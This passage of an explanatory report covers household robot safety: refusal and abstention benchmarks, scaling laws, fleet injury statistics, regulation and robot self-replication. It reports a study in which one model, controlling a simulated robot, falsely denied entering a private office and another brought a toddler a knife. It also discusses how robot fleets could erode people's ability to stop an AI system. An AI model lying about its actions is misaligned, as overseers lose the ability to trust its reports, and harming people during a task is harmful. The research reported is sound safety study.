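This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the right step is among those kept at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. A robot with a poor model has to ask for help more often. But the guarantee holds only on average, over situations that resemble the examples used to set the threshold, and a kitchen with a toddler in it may not resemble them. The rule also treats all errors alike, so a developer would need a stricter threshold for handling medicine than for making toast.

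Without such a rule, models seldom ask. PurSec Lab's *Embodied AI Abstention Benchmark* contains 6,069 flawed robot instructions that a model should question or decline. The share on which three models from before ER 2 did so was:

| Problem with the instruction | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object isn't there | 10.4% | 59.4% | 31.7% |
| Several objects fit the description | 0.0% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
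| It depends on someone's taste | 16.9% | 30.6% | 60.3% |
| It leaves out necessary details | 19.3% | 23.7% | 2.6% |
| The robot lacks the ability | 8.5% | 17.9% | 19.6% |
| It contradicts itself | 29.0% | 26.5% | 16.6% |
| It rests on a false assumption | 3.6% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| All instructions, including a few physically impossible ones | 12.9% | 26.4% | 16.5% |

When several objects fit the description, the models usually picked a plausible one instead of asking. A robot told to put "the cup" in the dishwasher might take one that someone is still drinking from. The benchmark measures only how often a model fails to ask when it should, so a model that asked about every instruction would get a perfect score even though it would be useless for clearing a table.

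Models also rarely refuse hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports the results of RoboHarm, a September 2026 test of three AI systems on real two-armed robots. In 300 trials of hazardous tasks, the systems explicitly refused on safety grounds only 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task.

Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark of unsafe tool calls, along with ER 2. According to Parada, it also measures whether a model can predict if a task is possible and whether it asks a person to step in when it is uncertain. Testing these abilities together with refusals makes sense, because a model that refused every task would avoid all unsafe calls but fail to distinguish possible tasks from impossible ones.

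The robot also needs someone to answer its question. The parent in the kitchen example has gone to look for a school bag and may not hear. If the robot asks where to put the hot coffee after picking it up, it has to keep holding the mug while the toddler walks round the table. If it asks first, it can leave the mug where it is and clear the plates until the parent comes back.

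## What changes as models, data and robot fleets grow

Robot policies improve fairly predictably as developers scale them up, so larger models and more data might fix many of the faults described so far, from dropped mugs to ignored instructions. But nearly all the measurements are of task success, and a higher success rate doesn't necessarily make it easier to specify what a robot should do, or to steer or stop it.

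### Scaling laws for robot policies

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources its developers put into it. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 research papers for suitable experiments and fitted a separate curve to each one. For data, the curve is

error rate = c · D^(−α) + E

where D is the number of demonstrations, *c* and E are constants, and the exponent α determines how quickly the error falls. Model size or computing power can take the place of D. Halving the part of the error above E takes 2^(1/α) times as much of the resource:

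| What grows | Median exponent | Increase needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.217 | 24 times |
| Model size | 0.172 | 56 times |
| Computing power used in training | 0.105 | 736 times |

More data reduces error much faster on tasks the policy saw in training than on new ones. The data exponent averaged 0.389 for familiar tasks and 0.155 for new ones, so halving the error takes about 6 times as much data on familiar tasks and 88 times as much on new ones. The slower rate matters for household robots, which start work in kitchens they have never seen.

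The best success rate in each experiment was 67% on average. At the median exponent, and with E at zero, cutting failures from 33% to 1% would take ten million times as much data. The typical experiment covered only a tenfold range, so this figure is not a forecast. The averages may be too favourable, because Sartor and Thompson left out the 13% of experiments with exponents outside 0 to 1, which would include any in which extra resources made the policy worse. Their figures for computing power all come from one paper.

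Developers can get a much steeper scaling curve by varying the places and objects they record. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes more than 15,000 test runs on real robots, which mostly poured water or placed a computer mouse on its pad. The gap between a policy's score and a perfect score shrank as a power law in the number of different places and objects in the recordings. The exponents ranged from 0.446 to 0.844, so halving the gap took between 2.3 and 4.7 times as many places or objects. Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 32 pairs of place and object, performance levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair.

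Four people then spent an afternoon recording two new tasks in this way, and the policies trained on those recordings succeeded about 90% of the time in eight places that were not in the recordings. A developer who can make 1,600 recordings of breakfast tables should therefore make them across 32 kitchens rather than in one. But each of these policies could do only one task. The formula for the mouse task also predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs.

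People can supply some of the training data instead of robots. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) trains a model on video that people film from their own viewpoint. When the amount of video increased from 100 to 50,000 hours, success on a simulated benchmark rose from 21.5 to 42.9% in randomised scenes, but stayed between 87.4 and 89.0% in ordinary scenes. The gain in randomised scenes is about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in video. If that rate continued, reaching 90% success there would take more than 40 billion hours of video.

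Small amounts of human video can also make robots perform worse. In *UniWAM* (2026), adding human video reduced performance on unfamiliar tasks until the training data reached about 1,000 hours.

Many of these scaling laws predict a model's error on recordings, which is easy to measure, rather than how well a robot performs. *EgoScale* (2026) found that both error and robot performance improved as human video grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. But *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* reports that error on held-out recordings often failed to match real-world performance, as the theory of compounding errors would suggest. *Physical AI* gives two more reasons not to apply language models' scaling laws to robots. Successive moments in a robot's recordings are so alike that much of the data is effectively repeated, and formulas based on computing power leave out the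 cost of robots, operators and resetting the scene.

#### Bigger models

Small models can lack the capacity to keep improving with more training. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes training on 270,000 hours of real manipulation, in which models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving.

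*ScaleVLA* tests a much wider range of model sizes, attaching the same action network to frozen vision-language models of between 2 and 552 billion parameters. On one set of simulated tasks, the largest model succeeded 87.8% of the time with 10 demonstrations per task, slightly more often than a 2-billion-parameter model did with 50. On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects or surroundings, the largest model succeeded 45.1% of the time and the best smaller one 31.3%. It also plugged in a real charger in 9 of 10 attempts, while a small model managed 4 of 10.

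Larger models didn't always do better. In one family, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 22.8% on LIBERO-PRO, while the version with 2 billion scored 29.3%. The largest model still failed more than half the time when the scene changed.

### Progress that arrives from outside robotics

Some of the fastest recent gains came from general models that had not been trained to control robots. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes how eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams of four and spent a day trying to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks, while the other completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

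Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed a false claim it found online, gave up on the easiest method, and needed a hint from the organisers.

The team with Claude also told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. The team had made an arithmetic error, and the robot did exactly as instructed, so an organiser had to grab it and switch it off.

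In June 2026, Anthropic repeated part of the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working by itself. A researcher plugged in a laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, give these times for the four tasks that both human teams had completed:

| Who did the work | Total time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
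| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Opus 4.1 could not have done this alone. When Anthropic tested the model before the first experiment, it got stuck on connecting to the robot. Ilie and colleagues attribute the improvement to general scaling, since Anthropic had made no concerted effort on robotics.

The newer model still couldn't fetch the ball. It could steer the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the start, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People with a hand-held controller managed this after some practice, by noticing how far the ball had strayed and adjusting the next push. The tasks that Claude finished so quickly consist mostly of writing code, which doesn't change while the model thinks, whereas a ball keeps rolling.

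#### From writing code to moving the arm

Newer models also choose the movements. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), OpenAI's general-purpose model can handle objects and navigate without training for the particular robot, and can recover from some failures. But it often struggles to tell whether it has succeeded or why it failed, and it can't reliably recover from irreversible mistakes. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), the same model used touch-sensor readings to correct its actions.

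It is also extremely slow. In one simulation in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), 30 seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each. The simulator had to hold the robot still in mid-stride during these calls, which took 2 hours and 46 minutes in total. *ScaleVLA* suggests a way to reduce the delay by using a large model's internal representation of the scene without generating text. Its median delay on a simulated kitchen benchmark was 216 milliseconds for a batch of movements, less than twice that of a small model.

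Playground, which sells evaluations, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that language models now hold the top two places in its index of robot control. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

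*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) gave language models control of a robot and scored their practical judgement separately from the skill of any vision-language-action model (VLA). In October 2025 the best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models did worst at planning a route in several steps and at understanding people. Extra training in embodied reasoning didn't raise the score.

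Those models are now more than a year old, and the gap has probably narrowed. *Blueprint-Bench 2*, also from Andon Labs, tests how well models draw floor plans from photographs of flats. Gemini 4 Carbon now matches human performance, scoring 0.586 out of a perfect 1. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model built for robots, ranks near the bottom. Drawing a floor plan requires no understanding of the people in the flat, so the results provide little evidence about the other weakness.

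The kitchen robot's abilities can change without anyone working on the robot. If its planner is a general model that the developer rents over the internet, a new version can arrive overnight, and most of the tests of that version will have been in text.

### Whether safety improves with scale

The scaling laws above cover success rates, task scores and prediction errors, but not harm. There is little evidence on how safety changes with scale, and most of it comes from comparing finished models, which differ in much more than size. Li and colleagues note that safety benchmarks have not kept up with what the models can do.

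*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five current Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about the situations. But when controlling a simulated robot, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers chose the situations to expose failures, so these rates don't estimate how often the models would fail in real homes. The two figures also come from different situations, so comparing them can't show whether a stronger model is safer.

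There is a simple reason to expect some harms to increase. When the task itself is dangerous,

P(harm) = P(robot goes ahead) × P(it succeeds, given that it goes ahead)

Suppose a robot attempts 80% of dangerous requests and succeeds in 40% of those attempts, so that 32% of dangerous requests lead to harm. If more data raises its success rate to 90% without changing its judgement, 72% will lead to harm. To return to 32%, the robot would have to attempt only about 36% of dangerous requests. In the HazardArena tests, VLAs likewise got better at dangerous tasks as they got better at safe ones.

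Harm from clumsiness should instead fall with scale. A robot that drops fewer mugs causes fewer spills, and a model that copes with unfamiliar kitchens gets into fewer situations that no demonstrator recorded. Total harm could therefore rise or fall, depending on which kind is more common in a given home.

Researchers could settle much of this with existing methods by keeping the design of a vision-language-action model (VLA) fixed, increasing one resource at a time, and testing every version on HazardArena's pairs of safe and dangerous scenes. The success rate in the safe scenes would measure skill, and the difference between that and the success rate in the dangerous scenes would measure judgement. The scaling exponent for that difference, which describes how fast it changes as the resource grows, would show whether robots trained on more data for gripping objects also learn when to leave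 them alone.

### One model in many robots

Robots that run the same model tend to make the same mistakes, whereas people doing the same job make different ones. Suppose each robot in a fleet of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error on any given day. The fleet averages one error a day whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is roughly 1 in 9 million. If they all have the same trigger, the fleet goes about 1,000 days without an error, and then every robot makes it at once.

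Real fleets lie between the two extremes, because kitchens differ. A shared failure could start with a faulty update, bad training data, or a pharmacy chain's new packaging that makes tablets look like sweets. Li and colleagues warn that developers often train VLAs on demonstrations from unvetted sources. In a fleet, one corrupted collection of demonstrations reaches every home. A correction spreads just as widely, which is an advantage over teaching a thousand people.

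#### How long it takes to show that a fleet is safe

If injuries occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This drops to 5% when λT is about 3. T hours without an injury therefore give 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

To show that robots cause fewer than one injury per million hours, a developer therefore needs about three million hours of operation without an injury. That is about eleven times the 270,000 hours of data on which Generalist trained GEN-0. At ten hours a day, one robot would take more than 800 years, the largest fleet described earlier (96 robots) would take eight and a half years, and 1,000 robots would take 300 days. If one injury occurs, the developer needs about 4.7 million hours in total.

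The calculation also assumes that the hours resemble the use people care about. If only 50 of the 1,000 robots work in homes with toddlers, it takes 16 years to show the same thing for those homes.

It also assumes that the model stays the same. A fleet of 1,000 robots that gets new weights every week collects 70,000 hours on each version. Even if no one is injured in that time, the data rule out only rates above one injury in about 23,000 hours. If developers first try an update on ten robots, they collect 700 hours in a week, and a week without injuries rules out only rates above one in 233 hours. A trial that small will detect a robot that keeps hitting people but not one that occasionally leaves tablets within reach.

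A large fleet reveals a bad model sooner, but people get hurt in the process. If the true rate is one injury per 100,000 hours and each robot works ten hours a day, 1,000 robots will cause the first injury after about ten days on average, whereas one robot would take about 27 years.

A growing fleet can also injure more people in total even as each robot becomes safer. Suppose injuries per hour fell with data as fast as task errors do on average, with an exponent of 0.276, though nobody has shown that they do. If a fleet and its data both grew tenfold, each robot would injure people just over half as often, but the fleet would injure about five times as many people.

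Stopping a whole fleet is harder than stopping one robot, because the same command reaches machines that are doing different things, and some will be idle while others are holding a pan. Each robot has to work out its own safe way to stop, even if it loses its connection. The UK already has a similar rule for drones, which must be able to return safely to the ground if their systems or communications fail, according to *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025).

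### Risks beyond the kitchen

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of AI systems with bodies into four groups:

- **Physical:** accidents, and deliberate harm by people who trick or misuse a robot.
- **Informational:** false statements, and surveillance by cameras that can move from room to room.
- **Economic:** lost jobs, greater inequality, and more power for whoever owns the robots.
- **Social:** discrimination, unclear responsibility when something goes wrong, and unhealthy attachment to machines.

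They then compared these with civilian rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Rules exist for physical and informational risks, though many need changes. They found a serious lack of rules for economic risks, whether from traditional robots, self-driving cars or software agents.

Even the stronger rules don't suit general-purpose robots well. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 forbids machines from acting outside their defined task and movement space, which makes sense for a welding arm. But a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has no defined set of tasks. The regulation also requires that people be able to correct a machine at all times. Perlo and colleagues ask whether correcting a robot means changing its actions as they happen or sending it a new model, and whether the user, the government or someone else should do it.

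One recommendation is that governments require safety tests and a certificate before a robot enters public use. Existing consumer laboratories check things like materials and locking mechanisms, and cannot realistically be expected to assess a robot's judgement. The certificate would also need rules for when the model's weights change, since otherwise it could describe a model that the robots stopped running months ago.

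#### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what happens if robots can make more robots. The number of robots would then grow exponentially. If it doubled every year, 10,000 robots would become 10 million in ten years, or in twenty years if it doubled every two.

Larger robot fleets could weaken people's ability to control an AI system by refusing to work for it, which doesn't depend on how the model was trained. An AI system in a data centre needs people to run the power supply, replace broken parts and make new chips. If robots maintained the data centres and power stations, people could no longer stop the system by refusing to work. Employers and governments need workers too. Perlo and colleagues expect employers with capable robots to rely less on human workers and respond less to their needs, and they warn that robots could give an authoritarian government both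 surveillance and physical force.

The strongest reply is that robots will depend on people until nearly all the work of making robots is automated. Suppose robots do 90% of that work and people do the remaining 10%. With the same number of people, output can grow at most tenfold, however many robots there are. The last tasks to be automated are likely to be the ones that need the most dexterity, where robots are weakest. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* gives success rates for Gemini Robotics 2 of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 44% for tying a rubbish bag and 40% for sealing a plastic bag.

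Small error rates compound over long tasks. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 300-step assembly without an error about 5% of the time. Factories can tolerate some failures because they inspect and repeat steps, but The Robot Report quotes Generalist as cautioning that some tasks need success rates above 99% to be useful.

Hardware also limits the growth of robot fleets. Many robot bodies come from China, and The Next Web reports that the United States has moved to ban future sales of them. Robots wear out, so one that lasts five years increases the total number of robots only if it helps make more than one replacement in that time.

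The energy needed to run robots' models matters more as fleets grow. *ScaleVLA* runs on four H200 graphics cards. If each draws 700 watts, the robot's model uses 2.8 kilowatts continuously, about as much as an electric kettle. A million robots, each with its own four cards, would need 2.8 gigawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors, not counting the power to move. Sharing cards between robots and using smaller models would reduce this.

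Deployment is still at an early stage. Google was working with just over 100 trusted testers when it released Gemini Robotics 2, and The Next Web judged that such machines were far from ready for the home. Forecasts of household robots have often been too optimistic. Bhamidipaty and colleagues recall an analyst who said in 1983 that the real market was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who in 2005 expected a robot in every household by 2020.

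The best argument on the other side is the recent pace of progress. Playground projects that if progress continues at its pace since September 2026, the best system will succeed at 90% of the hardest tasks in a major test on real robots by late 2027, taking minutes and costing about $12 per task. That projection is based on three months of data. At that price, few families would use a robot to clear the breakfast table, but a factory might use one for a job it can't find workers to do.
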